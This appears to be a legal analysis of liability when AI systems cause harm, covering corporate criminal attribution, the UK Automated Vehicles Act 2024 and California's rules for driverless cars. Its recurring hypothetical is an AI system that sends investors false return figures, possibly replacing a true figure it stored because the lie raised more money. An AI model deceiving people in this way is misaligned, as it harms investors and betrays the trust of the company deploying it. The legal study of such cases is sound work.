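Australia's rule is the most promising for a prosecutor. An AI system is unlikely to be an "employee, agent or officer", but a pattern in its behaviour might be a "practice" within the part of the company that uses it. If the system lied to customers every day and nobody checked, a prosecutor could argue that the lying was part of the company's culture, or that the lack of checks was a failure to maintain a proper culture. No court has decided whether software can be part of a company's culture.

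### The letters to investors

The Law Commission's example of the AI system that sends investors false statements tests all four rules. Nobody at the company reads the statements before they go out. Suppose the company's fund returned 4 per cent last year and the statements put the figure at 9 per cent.

Section 89 of the *Financial Services Act 2012* has two mental elements. The person making the statement must know that it is false or be reckless about whether it is. They must also intend to induce somebody to make an investment decision, or be reckless about whether the statement may do so. The second element would be easy to prove against whoever set up the system, because the letters exist to persuade people to invest, so the dispute would be about the first. An individual faces up to ten years in prison, and a company faces a fine.

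The table assumes that the United States and Australia had an identical offence and that the company "made" the statements in its letters.

| What people at the company knew | Directing mind | Section 250 | US employee rule | Australian culture rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody considered that the system might lie | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Arguable, if the company's culture led to the lies |
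| An accountant knows the true return and a clerk has seen the letters, but neither knows both facts | Not guilty | Not guilty | Disputed | Arguable, on the same basis |
| A junior employee realises the letters are false and keeps the system running to help the company | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty if the culture encouraged or tolerated this |
| The head of investor relations realises it and keeps the system running | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty, unless the company proves due care |
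| The board realises it and keeps the system running | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |

The Australian column is partly theoretical, because Australia excludes its financial services offences from the culture rule. Under a separate provision, the test for those offences is the state of mind of the director, employee or agent who engaged in the conduct.

Section 250 makes the most difference in the case of the head of investor relations. Under *Tesco*, the company would argue that this person answered to the board and was not its directing mind. Now it would have to argue that someone who runs its dealings with investors does not manage a substantial part of its activities, which is a weak argument for a company that sells investments.

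The prosecution would still have to show that the head of investor relations made the statements, since section 250 requires the manager personally to commit the offence. The Commission's assumption that the company made them does not establish that the manager did. Prosecutors could compare the manager to Coscia, the trader whose program placed his orders for him, but the comparison works only for letters sent after the manager learned of the lies and chose to leave the system running. The older test may be easier to satisfy on this point. Because the letters go out in the company's name, a court might treat the company as making the statements itself and look to a director only for the mental element.

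Section 89 also covers anyone who dishonestly conceals material facts in order to influence an investment decision, including a decision not to use existing rights. A manager who discovers that investors are relying on the false 9 per cent, and hides the true figure so that they will not withdraw their money, could commit this version of the offence without making any statement.

In the first row, the Commission's own case, there is no individual whose guilty mind could be attributed to the company under any rule, unless somebody was reckless. The most likely candidate is whoever approved sending the letters unread. If that person was a senior manager who had seen evidence that the system invented figures, section 250 removes the old difficulty over rank, and the case would depend mainly on whether they were reckless. The Commission notes M. Dsouza's view that criminal law can already cope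 with AI, at least in the medium term. That view is more plausible for this example now that a head of department's recklessness can count as the company's, but that change does not help where the people in charge honestly believed that the system was reliable.

### Diamantis's proposal

American law defines a company's state of mind through that of its employees, according to *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, Corporate Crime Reporter's account of the work of Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa. Diamantis thinks these rules will fail as companies replace employees with software. A company that hands decisions to algorithms has fewer guilty minds to answer for, even if it does as much harm as before. In a 2025 survey cited by Brady, a commentator on Diamantis's work, almost 40 per cent of companies aimed to replace parts of their workforce with AI.

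Diamantis has developed his answer in several articles. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) borrows from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a mind can extend beyond the brain. In their example, a man with Alzheimer's disease looks up a museum's address in a notebook that he always carries, and the notebook serves as his memory. Diamantis argues that when an algorithm does the remembering or deciding that employees used to do, the law should sometimes treat the company as knowing what the algorithm stores and intending what it decides. In the investor example, the company would be treated as knowing that the return was 4 per cent because the system had that figure when it wrote 9.

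The conduct element needs a separate argument, which Diamantis (2021) makes in *Algorithms Acting Badly*. The law treats employees' acts as the company's because the company controls its employees, benefits from what they do, and is best placed to correct them when they misbehave. Diamantis argues that the same reasons apply to a company's algorithms. *Employed Algorithms* turns this argument into a test. An algorithm is "employed" if a company exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. Under this test, if such an algorithm causes criminal harm, the company should be liable as if a human employee had caused it.

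The investment company would easily meet this test. It chose the system's task, could switch it off and received the investors' money. In the United States, a human salesperson who knowingly sent the same false letters would make the company guilty, and Diamantis would reach the same result for the software. A practical advantage of his approach is that courts would not have to recognise AI systems as legal persons, because the defendant would be the company.

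One objection is that the comparison with an employee leaves out the mental element. An employee's false statement makes a company guilty of fraud only if the employee knew it was untrue or was reckless about it. A court that treats the system as an employee therefore still has to decide whether the system "knew" that 9 per cent was false. It could look at how the system works, for example at whether it stored the true figure and replaced it because the false one raised more money. If the court skipped that inquiry, the company would be strictly liable for whatever its software did, and calling the software an employee would only disguise the change to strict liability.

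If stored information counted as knowledge, a large bank would know of almost every fraud its customers commit, because the evidence is somewhere in its billions of records. Diamantis proposes attributing such information to a company only sometimes. A sensible limit would be to attribute only the information that a system used in making the decision. That limit works for the investor letters, but it could reward a company for building systems that ignore inconvenient data.

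The control test is also hard to apply when several companies share a system. The investment company may rent its model from an AI developer that trained it, can change its behaviour overnight and earns a fee for every letter. Both companies then have some control over the system and some benefit from it. If both count as employing the algorithm, the developer could be guilty of crimes in thousands of businesses that it knows nothing about. If only the investment company does, liability falls on the company that is less able to find out why the system produces false statements.

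A company could also be guilty even if everyone in it had behaved well. Defenders of this result can point to American law, under which Hilton was guilty despite its managers' instructions, but in that case a person had chosen to break the law. With an algorithm there might be no culpable person, and the conviction would rest entirely on the company having been in a position to prevent the harm. That may be a good reason to make the company pay, but it is a weaker reason to brand it a criminal. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, acknowledges that a workable scheme is hard to design and concludes that most available models fail the essay's criteria, which include good outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption.

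The employee model would also be less effective in England than in the United States. An English company is not guilty of fraud just because a junior employee commits it, so treating the letter-writing system as a junior employee would not lead to a conviction. To change that, Parliament would have to replace the word "individual" in section 250 and decide how much of a company's business a system must run before it counts as senior.

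## How does the UK's Automated Vehicles Act deal with the missing state of mind?

Diamantis would treat what a company's software stores and decides as part of the company's mind. The UK Parliament took a simpler approach to self-driving vehicles and stopped looking for a guilty mind. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, when a car breaks a traffic law while driving itself, courts will normally convict nobody. Instead, the government can order the company behind the car to fix the problem, make it pay, or take its cars off the road. The serious crimes the Act creates mainly concern what companies tell the regulator and whether a vehicle has permission to drive itself.

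The Act covers England, Wales and Scotland. It largely follows the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the report of a four-year review. The Act's central provisions had not come into force by late July 2026, so no court has interpreted them.

### Three new roles

The Act gives special treatment only to vehicles that pass its self-driving test. The transport secretary must be satisfied that the vehicle can travel "safely and legally" in specified places and conditions, with nobody controlling it or watching the road ready to step in. Tesla's Autopilot would fail, because its drivers have to stay attentive. For a vehicle that passes, the Act creates three roles:

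- The authorised self-driving entity (section 6) has general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. It may be the carmaker, the software developer or a joint venture between them. Every authorised vehicle must have one at all times.
- The user-in-charge (section 46) is a person in the vehicle who is in position to control it but is not doing so, such as someone reading in the driving seat on a motorway.
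- The no-user-in-charge operator (section 12) is a licensed body that oversees journeys with nobody in position to drive. Its general responsibility is to detect problems on the journey and respond to them.

A robotaxi company could be both the entity and the operator. Its passengers have no special status, since they are not in a position to drive.

### The person in the driving seat

Section 47 protects a user-in-charge from conviction for offences that stem from how the car drives. If the man whose car went through his neighbour's wall had been awake in the driving seat, reading a book, he would have committed neither careless driving nor criminal damage, because the immunity covers more than traffic offences. It can even continue after he takes back the controls, if the car leaves him in a situation where a careful and competent driver could not have avoided the offence.

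For crimes of intent, the immunity usually adds little, because someone reading a book has no intention about the car's path. It matters more for strict liability offences. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) justify the immunity partly on the ground that many offences about how a vehicle behaves are strict liability. The Law Commissions argued more simply that if the government tells people they need not watch the road, it cannot fairly prosecute them for failing to watch it.

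As worded, the Act's immunity does not depend on the user's state of mind. If a user looks up from his book, sees the car heading for a wall, and does nothing because he wants the wall damaged, he still appears to be immune.

Section 48 sets out four exceptions:

- The car has told the user to take over (a "transition demand"), and the time allowed has run out. The user keeps the immunity if the car then fails to deal safely with the lack of a response, as its authorisation requires.
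- The user gets out and leaves the car somewhere illegal.
- The car uses a road without paying a toll or charge.
- The car is driving itself outside its authorised places or conditions because the user deliberately interfered with its equipment, or knew that someone else had.

The Law Commissions imagined somebody using a hairdryer to warm a temperature sensor so that a car not designed for freezing weather would drive. They rejected a wider exception, like the one in French law, for users who fail to follow the terms of use. They feared that manufacturers would write ever longer terms and leave users to judge whether rain was moderate or heavy.

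In other respects, section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver, who is still responsible for being drunk, lacking a licence or carrying an unbelted child. According to the Department for Transport, a user-in-charge must also be awake. A court that agreed might hold that the sleeping owner in the original example was never in position to control the car and so had no immunity.

A person who relies on the immunity in a criminal trial also bears the burden of proving that they were the user-in-charge at the time and had not let a transition demand expire.

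### What counts as a traffic infraction

Once the user is immune, the regulator needs a way to identify bad driving, so section 44 defines a traffic infraction. A vehicle commits an infraction if, while driving itself, it does anything that would have been an offence, or would have incurred a penalty charge, had an individual been in control.

Many offences depend on the offender's state of mind, but an imaginary driver has none. Section 44(3) therefore assumes that "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of that driver. The regulator must imagine a human driving the car exactly as it drove itself, and ask whether that conduct alone would be enough for a conviction.

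Strict liability offences such as speeding satisfy this test easily. Careless driving does too, because a court compares the driving with that of a competent and careful driver and does not need to know what the defendant was thinking. Dangerous driving also satisfies it, because a court asks whether the driving fell far below that standard and whether the danger would have been obvious to such a driver. A car can therefore commit the infraction of causing death by dangerous driving, but not one that corresponds to murder, because murder requires intention.

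| What the car does | Offence or charge for a human driver | Mental element | Infraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at 37 mph in a 30 mph zone | Speeding | None | Yes |
| Enters a bus lane | Penalty charge | None | Yes |
| Cuts in front of a cyclist | Careless driving | None, because the standard is objective | Yes |
| Goes through a garden wall | Criminal damage | Intention or recklessness | No |
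| Goes through a garden wall | Careless driving | None, because the standard is objective | Yes |
| Stops across the road in front of a fire engine | Wilful obstruction of the highway or the police | Wilfulness | No |
| Stops across the road in front of a fire engine | Obstructing emergency workers (2006 Act) | None stated, but courts may presume one | Disputed |

One suitable offence is enough, so for the car that goes through the wall, the regulator can rely on careless driving and ignore criminal damage.

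The blocked fire engine is harder, because even the broad *Arrowsmith* test for obstructing a highway requires an exercise of free will, which is a fact about somebody's mind. Causing or permitting a vehicle to stand so that it obstructs the road unnecessarily is also a minor offence. But the Scottish Law Commission notes in a background paper that "causing or permitting" involves a mental element, unlike the strict liability offences the paper discusses.

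The regulator's best argument is probably careless driving, which includes driving without reasonable consideration for other road users. Many careful drivers would stop for a siren, so the first few seconds are easy to defend. A careful driver who then saw a fire engine stuck in front of the car would reverse or pull into a driveway, so a car that stays put for five minutes has probably committed an infraction. The regulator could also use Scotland's law on obstructing emergency workers, because its "ought to know" standard doesn't require proof of what anybody knew.

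The assumption can also help the company. When a court judges careless driving, it considers what the driver could be expected to notice and anything else the driver is shown to have known. Suppose a car's radar detects a child behind a parked van, where no human could have seen the child, and the car does not slow down. The radar log proves what the car detected, but section 44 concerns an imaginary person, and nothing can be proved about what that person knew. On this reading, the car's better perception does not raise the standard for its driving. The regulator could reply that a person in control of that car would have been expected to look at its display.

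### Defences that depend on belief

It is less clear what happens when the driver's state of mind would be a defence, because the words "nothing can be proved" could refer to proof by the prosecution or by the defence.

In *Harding v Price* (1948), a driver had not noticed his trailer hitting a car. The High Court held that a driver who did not know of an accident could not be convicted of failing to report it, but that the driver had to prove he did not know. The same reasoning applies to the duty to stop after an accident, which the Law Commissions regard as part of driving. If a self-driving car clips a cyclist, fails to detect the contact and drives on, the imaginary driver cannot prove that he did not know. The car has therefore committed the infraction of failing to stop, although a human who had noticed nothing could have been acquitted.

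Duress of circumstances is more difficult because the burden of proof works differently. The defence depends on what the driver reasonably believed, and once there is some evidence of that belief, the prosecution has to disprove the defence. In *R v Willer* (1986), the Court of Appeal quashed the reckless driving conviction of a man who had driven along a pavement to escape a gang of youths who were threatening to kill him.

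Suppose a self-driving car mounts the pavement to get its passenger away from attackers. The more sensible view is that the car has committed an infraction, because nobody can produce evidence of the imaginary driver's belief and so the defence never arises. One could argue instead that there is no infraction because the prosecution can never disprove that belief, but the same argument would excuse a car that mounted the pavement for no good reason. Finding an infraction here is harsh, but less so than it would be in a criminal court, because the transport secretary can choose whether to impose any sanction and can take the attackers into account.

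### When a police officer signals to the car

Section 57 lets anyone who suspects that a vehicle is driving itself, and who would have a statutory power to direct its driver if it had one, give the same direction to the vehicle through an "appropriate communication" with its equipment. A communication is appropriate if the equipment could reasonably be expected to receive and react to it, given its design and the conditions of the vehicle's authorisation.

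A raised hand may therefore count if the car's designers have built it to recognise hand signals, or if its authorisation requires this. Shouting at the car, as Banda did in Dallas, probably would not. A call to the company's remote assistant does not clearly count either, because the officer would be talking to a person, not the car.

When regulators decide whether a vehicle has committed an infraction, they treat an officer's direction to the vehicle as if it had been given to a driver. But there still has to be an offence that a driver would commit by ignoring the direction, and the assumption about the driver's mental state still applies. Under section 163 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver who "fails" to stop when a constable in uniform requires it commits an offence, and that wording suits a machine well. Section 35 of the same Act covers drivers who neglect or refuse to follow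 an officer's traffic directions. Nobody can prove that an imaginary driver refused, but a regulator could argue that neglect is objective. The Department for Transport considers it an infraction when a vehicle does not stop when directed.

The position is weaker for instructions that go beyond ordinary traffic directions. In *Johnson v Phillips*, where a motorist refused to reverse for ambulances, the offence was wilful obstruction. If no other offence applies, a self-driving car can ignore the same instruction without committing an infraction. A regulator would again have to argue that the car's behaviour was careless.

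Instead of obeying a direction itself, a car with a user-in-charge can immediately ask the user to take over and tell them the substance of the direction before the transition period ends. The direction then binds the user once they take control or the period ends, whichever comes first.

Section 58 will also allow constables and official vehicle examiners to seize a vehicle if they reasonably think this is necessary and reasonably suspect that it has committed an infraction or is causing danger or inconvenience to the public with nobody in control. The officer behind the stuck taxi would not have to consider anyone's state of mind, but nobody can use this power until the government makes regulations about what happens to seized vehicles.

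### What happens after an infraction

In a typical case described by the Law Commissions, a speed camera catches a car doing 37 miles per hour in a 30 zone, and the police write to its registered keeper. The keeper replies with data showing that the car was driving itself. The police then pass the case to the regulator, which finds out from the company how and why the car was speeding. The Commissions did not want the company simply to receive the £130 charge a human might get. They expected most infractions to come from missed signs and out-of-date maps, which the company would need to correct across its whole fleet.

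The Act gives the transport secretary the regulatory powers, which include demanding documents and interviews. An interview notice can name anyone who has done paid work for the company, even if they have no other connection with the UK, so it could cover a remote assistant in the Philippines. The courts generally cannot use what interviewees say as evidence against them, except in prosecutions for offences such as giving false information.

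If satisfied that a vehicle has committed an infraction, the transport secretary may do any of the following:

- issue a compliance notice (section 34), which requires the authorised self-driving entity to take steps to make similar infractions less likely
- issue a redress notice (section 35), which requires the entity to put right or compensate for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users
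- impose a monetary penalty (section 36), up to a maximum that regulations must set and may base on turnover
- change, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation (section 8)

If the infraction was wholly the fault of a no-user-in-charge operator that broke its licensing rules, the operator, not the entity, faces the first three sanctions for that breach.

One infraction is enough legal ground to withdraw an authorisation, which may cover every vehicle of a certain type. Withdrawal can therefore have far greater consequences than a speeding fine, although the Law Commissions saw suspension and withdrawal as a last resort. The transport secretary can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while making enquiries.

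Redress notices can compensate people only for harm they suffer as road users. The Commissions gave the example of bus passengers delayed by cars that repeatedly misuse bus lanes. In the fire engine case, a notice could compensate drivers stuck behind the taxi, but not the family whose house burned down. The owner of the garden wall should not need a notice, because the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the car's insurer pay for damage the car causes while driving itself.

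### Does criminal liability pass to the company?

News reports often described the scheme as transferring liability from driver to company. *Can drivers be responsible for AV offences?* (Spencer, 2022) reported that the manufacturer of the driving system would be responsible for driving offences. TransportXtra's *Law Commission recommends Automated Vehicles Act with new regulatory powers* also said the company would be liable. Even the Department for Transport writes that the regulated companies "will assume liability" for how a vehicle drives.

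That is wrong as a statement about criminal law, because no section makes the authorised self-driving entity guilty of the offence a human driver would have committed. When a self-driving car speeds, the vehicle commits an infraction, which is not a crime, and nobody gets a conviction or penalty points. The Act describes the sanctions in sections 34 to 36 as civil, and the Department's notes elsewhere describe the entity as subject to "civil sanctions". The Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* was also more careful than the headlines, stating that the entity would face regulatory sanctions.

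Section 47 protects only the user-in-charge, so companies and engineers can still be criminally liable. A company that runs its fleet with unreasonable risks can be prosecuted under the Health and Safety at Work Act, and one whose senior managers grossly mismanage safety can be guilty of corporate manslaughter if someone dies as a result. An engineer who kills someone by programming a car to run them down is still guilty of murder.

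The Law Commissions preferred regulatory sanctions because criminal ones can be expensive, slow and uncertain. They also wanted companies to learn from infractions, which can be an early sign that something is wrong with a vehicle even if nobody gets hurt. In the first consultation, 84 of the 101 respondents on this point agreed that a regulator should investigate and sanction infractions, and six disagreed.

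Some supporters had practical objections. The Institute of Highway Engineers warned that investigating every infraction would be "an impossibly large task", and the Commissions agreed that the regulator should rely on reports from the police and local councils. Five AI, a self-driving software company, pointed out that a fix ordered by the regulator could break something else. The Commissions accepted that the regulator should specify the result for technical problems and leave the method to the company, and the Act allows for this.

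The stronger objection concerns deaths. *No box for robot*, a Daily Journal commentary on California law, argues that nothing is lost when a company gets a notice for a moving violation, because those offences never depended on a mental state, but that homicide is different. Under the British scheme, a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian by driving dangerously commits the same kind of infraction as one that strays into a bus lane, and the same notices are available, although the penalty can be much larger. A bereaved family might reasonably feel that a penalty notice does not reflect what happened. The Commissions had suggested a "restorative conference" where managers could meet the victim or the family and explain the accident, but the Act's list of sanctions does not include one.

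If nobody at the company was at fault, a conviction would falsely imply that somebody was. If somebody was at fault, prosecutors can still use the ordinary offences, which are as hard to prove as before.

### The crimes that remain

The Act's most important crimes concern the information companies give the regulator, which depends on them to disclose what their vehicles can do and what has gone wrong. According to the Department for Transport, the Law Commissions found that existing offences such as fraud and corporate manslaughter left gaps. Section 53 also makes it a crime to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight, by adding sections 34B and 34C to the Road Traffic Act 1988.

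| Offence | What the prosecution must prove about state of mind | Defence that the accused must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company gives false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide it when required (s. 24(1) and (3)) | Nothing | It took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence | Five years |
| Anyone destroys, suppresses or alters required safety information (s. 24(4)) | Intention to prevent accurate information from being provided | None | Five years |
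| A section 24 offence, followed by a death or serious injury of the kind that the information would have warned about (s. 25) | Nothing further | The section 24 offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk | 14 years |
| Nominated individual, when the company commits an information offence (s. 26) | Nothing | The individual took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence | Same as for the company's offence |
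| Senior manager, when the company commits an information offence (s. 27) | The manager consented to the offence or connived in it | None | Same as for the company's offence |
| Using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight (s. 53, new s. 34B) | Nothing | The accused did not know the relevant facts and could not reasonably have been expected to know them | Two years; life if the vehicle kills someone |

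Section 20 creates similar offences of failing to comply with a demand for information or an interview, with a maximum of two years.

These offences largely avoid the problem of the missing state of mind, because the company commits the crime when it reports to the regulator, not when the car drives. In the roadworks example, a company's engineers found that their software misread lane closures after dark. Suppose the regulator demands everything the company knows about roadworks, the company leaves out this finding, and a month later one of its cars seriously injures a worker at night. A prosecutor who charged reckless endangerment would have to prove that somebody was reckless. Under section 25, the prosecutor has to prove only that the company failed to provide the information, that the information would have revealed a higher risk of that kind of incident, and that such an incident then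 caused the injury.

The company could defend itself by proving that it had been diligent about its reporting. This defence might cover a clerk's mistake made despite good checks, but it would not cover a decision not to look for unfavourable test results. The company cannot blame the omission on software that compiled the report, because the offence does not depend on what anybody knew. The Act is much stricter here than the rules on false statements to investors, which require knowledge or recklessness.

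The nominated individual is a person the company may have to appoint, with their consent, to be responsible for its information. Under section 26, this individual can be guilty even if the company has a defence. If the individual skipped the company's excellent checks, they could be convicted and the company acquitted.

Section 27 makes a senior manager guilty of the company's crime if the manager consented to it or connived in it. This is the reverse of section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, which makes a company guilty of its senior manager's crime. A manager who doesn't know about an omission can't consent to it.

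It is less clear whether these individuals could face the 14-year maximum. Section 25 applies to a person who has committed the company's offence under section 24, and both "also" commit that offence, so the plain words seem to include them. The Department for Transport, however, describes the version of section 25 about false or withheld information as an offence of the regulated company.

The offence of driverless use covers somebody who tricks a car into setting off empty, and a user who climbs into the back seat on the motorway. The sleeping owner would also be at risk if a court held that he was not in position to control the car. The Law Commissions had recommended a related offence of being carried without a user-in-charge. Respondents worried about passengers who were children, blind or asleep, so the Commissions proposed requiring the prosecution to prove that the passenger knew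 or ought to have known the facts. The Act uses a similar standard for driverless use, but requires the accused to prove their ignorance.

This offence also backs the civil sanctions with criminal liability. If the transport secretary suspends a robotaxi fleet's authorisation and the company keeps the cars on the road without drivers, it commits the offence of driverless use, because the self-driving feature no longer counts as authorised. The company cannot plausibly claim ignorance once it has received the notice. If one of those cars kills somebody, the company is guilty of the version of the offence that carries a life sentence for individuals, even if the car was driving as designed.

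### What is in force

Most of this is not yet in force. The rules on tampering with a vehicle's software and fitting unsuitable software took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of Part 5, which creates permits for self-driving taxi and bus services, followed on 15 May. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that restrictions on marketing cars as "self-driving" will apply from 7 January 2027.

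The immunity, the infraction test, the sanctions and the information offences were not yet in force in the summer of 2026. The official online text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, current to 20 July, marked section 44 as "prospective". The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and the consultation on the draft ran until 9 September. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

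The government has opened a pilot scheme for self-driving taxis and buses, and Simmons & Simmons expected the first passenger services before the end of 2026. Until the rest of the Act comes into force, a pilot vehicle that blocks a fire engine cannot commit a traffic infraction, and a prosecutor has to rely on the ordinary obstruction offences.

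## Why could US police not ticket a driverless car, and what has replaced the ticket?

Early on 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found nobody in the driver's seat. They wrote no ticket, and the department joked online that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (Newsday, 2025). The officers had to contact the company instead, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*.

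The officers could not write a ticket for the illegal U-turn because there was no driver to give it to. The missing state of mind was not the obstacle, because an illegal U-turn, like most minor traffic offences, is a strict liability offence. With a human at the wheel, the officers would have had to prove only that the car made the turn.

### A ticket needs a driver

A San Bruno sergeant, Scott Smithmatungol, told NBC News that state law allowed officers to cite only human drivers for moving violations. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* adds that this is generally a good rule, because it punishes the bad driver rather than the car's owner. The ticket also goes on the driver's licence. In Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor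 Vehicles (DMV), explains that police could not ticket driverless cars because they had to issue a citation to "a licensed person", and a driverless car has none.

A lawyer might have tried to get round this by arguing that Waymo is the operator of its own taxis. California's Vehicle Code counts a corporation as a "person", and its division on autonomous vehicles defines the "operator" of a car with nobody in the driver's seat as the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". But that definition applies only within that division, and the ordinary rules of the road are elsewhere in the code and address drivers. It is also unclear who causes the technology to engage when a company sends out the car and a passenger taps a button to start the ride, and a police officer at the roadside is badly placed to settle that.

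For a time, San Francisco police could not ticket a driverless Waymo for running a red light, but the city could still fine the company for illegal parking, because parking tickets go on the car and the registered owner has to pay. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, and the company paid $957,008 in fines, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). That is about 11 tickets a day in 2025 and 21 a day in 2026.

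### The notice of noncompliance

California had already legislated. The governor approved California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) exactly a year before the San Bruno stop, but its replacement for the ticket could not start until the DMV had written the detailed rules. Those took effect on 1 July 2026. If the San Bruno officers stopped the same car today, this is what would happen:

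1. An officer who sees the U-turn fills in a notice of noncompliance. It confirms that the car was driving itself and gives the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate.
2. The officer leaves the notice in the car, where the company keeps the registration and insurance papers, or hands it to an employee who comes to the scene. An officer who sees a violation but does not stop the car must send the notice to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours.
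3. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer has marked it for priority review, because the driving seemed dangerous, the company has 24 hours.
4. The DMV reviews the incident. It can demand video, sensor data and a record of the steering and braking commands that the software gave.
5. The DMV decides what the company must put right. If the company cannot fix the problem, or the violations continue, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit.

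The notice goes to the "manufacturer". If someone converts an ordinary car by installing self-driving technology, the statute treats the converter as the manufacturer, so the notice for a Jaguar that Waymo has converted goes to Waymo rather than Jaguar.

The 72-hour report depends on the company's cooperation, since in a traffic stop the only copy of the notice may be the one in the glove compartment. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a company that reports late may lose its permit or have it restricted. The officer's department will normally know that it issued the notice, so losing one is risky for the company.

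A notice records an officer's allegation. It carries no fine, leads to no conviction and puts no points on anyone's licence, though journalists have usually called the notices tickets, as in KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may still dispute what happened or whether it was a violation.

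A company therefore pays less for an illegal U-turn than a human driver would, at least at first. But a notice can start an inquiry into the company's whole fleet, while a ticket affects only one person's right to drive.

### What the DMV can do with a permit

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the sanctions for companies that operate commercially. The DMV can restrict the number of cars, the hours, the area or the types of road, or require a human to be in each car. It can also suspend or revoke the permit. The article gives the DMV no power to fine a company for a notice.

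The DMV must normally give 30 days' written warning. It can act immediately in some cases, including when it finds that the cars pose an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The DMV must lift a restriction once satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

The DMV used this power in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and it stopped using them everywhere (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This cost the company more than any fine for a bad manoeuvre would have.

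The DMV can act without a notice. Its rules let it question a company about any credible report, including one on a "publicly accessible platform", which would cover a video like the one from Interstate 280. It also does not need to find that anyone at the company was careless or intended harm, because the term "imminent hazard" describes the cars.

There seems to be no published count of the notices so far, and neither the statute nor the deployment rules require the DMV to publish one, so it is hard to judge whether police are using them. Officers may issue a notice but do not have to, and some may still phone the company instead, as they did before.

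### Thirty seconds and two minutes

Assembly Bill 1777 also created duties towards emergency services, which came into force on the same day as the notices. They apply to companies whose cars have no human operator on board:

- The company must run a dedicated emergency phone line whenever its cars are on the road, and a human must pick up within 30 seconds.
- Each car must have a two-way voice link through which police or firefighters can reach a human within 30 seconds.
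- That human must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the emergency services direct, or let them move it themselves.
- Police, firefighters and dispatchers can send an "emergency geofencing message", which names an area that the cars must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to send that instruction to its fleet.

The second and third duties do not apply in full to heavy goods vehicles, for which the DMV can write separate rules.

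The statute's two-minute deadline applies only to instructing the cars to leave the area, though some reports have overstated it. KTVU, for example, describes it as a duty to clear the cars within two minutes. If a car receives the instruction promptly and then gets stuck in traffic or freezes across the street, the company has not missed the deadline. The 30-second rule similarly covers only how long a firefighter waits for an answer, with no set time for moving the car after that. In Dallas, the constable's longer wait came after he had reached a remote employee.

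A local service that wants to send geofencing messages must first tell the company, which then has 30 business days to explain how to do so. A fire department that had not arranged this before a fire would have to use the phone instead.

The statute enforces these duties through the permit. The DMV may not renew or reinstate a permit, or let a company expand the conditions in which its cars drive, unless the company certifies that it complies in full. Conklin (2026), a lobbyist for the League of California Cities, argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that this still left a gap, because companies did not have to send anyone to the scene and local crews could end up dealing with the car themselves.

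### Penalties for blocking emergency services

California's Senate Bill 1246, which became law on 30 September 2026, introduced new fines for blocking emergency services. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum at $10,000 for an obstruction lasting more than 30 minutes.

Civil courts, not the police or the DMV, will impose these penalties. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), a city attorney or county counsel has to sue the company, and the money goes to the city or county that brought the case. A violation is not a crime under the bill, which will not take effect until 1 July 2028.

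The 30-minute threshold is far longer than the delays in Austin and Dallas, or the five minutes the fire engine lost in the English example. It makes more sense for cars that break down completely, such as the Waymos that ran out of battery in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 and had to wait for tow trucks.

Other parts of the bill may do more for a waiting fire crew. Companies will have to send a technician immediately when the emergency services ask for one, and the DMV must set reasonable response times. Companies must also report obstructions and response times to the DMV every quarter, and the DMV must publish summary figures. The bill requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. This may not affect Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who advise the software but do not drive the cars.

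The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) questioned some details of a June draft of the bill, including a requirement that any contractor supplying technicians employ at least 50 of them. The committee pointed out that a small local tow company might reach a stuck car sooner.

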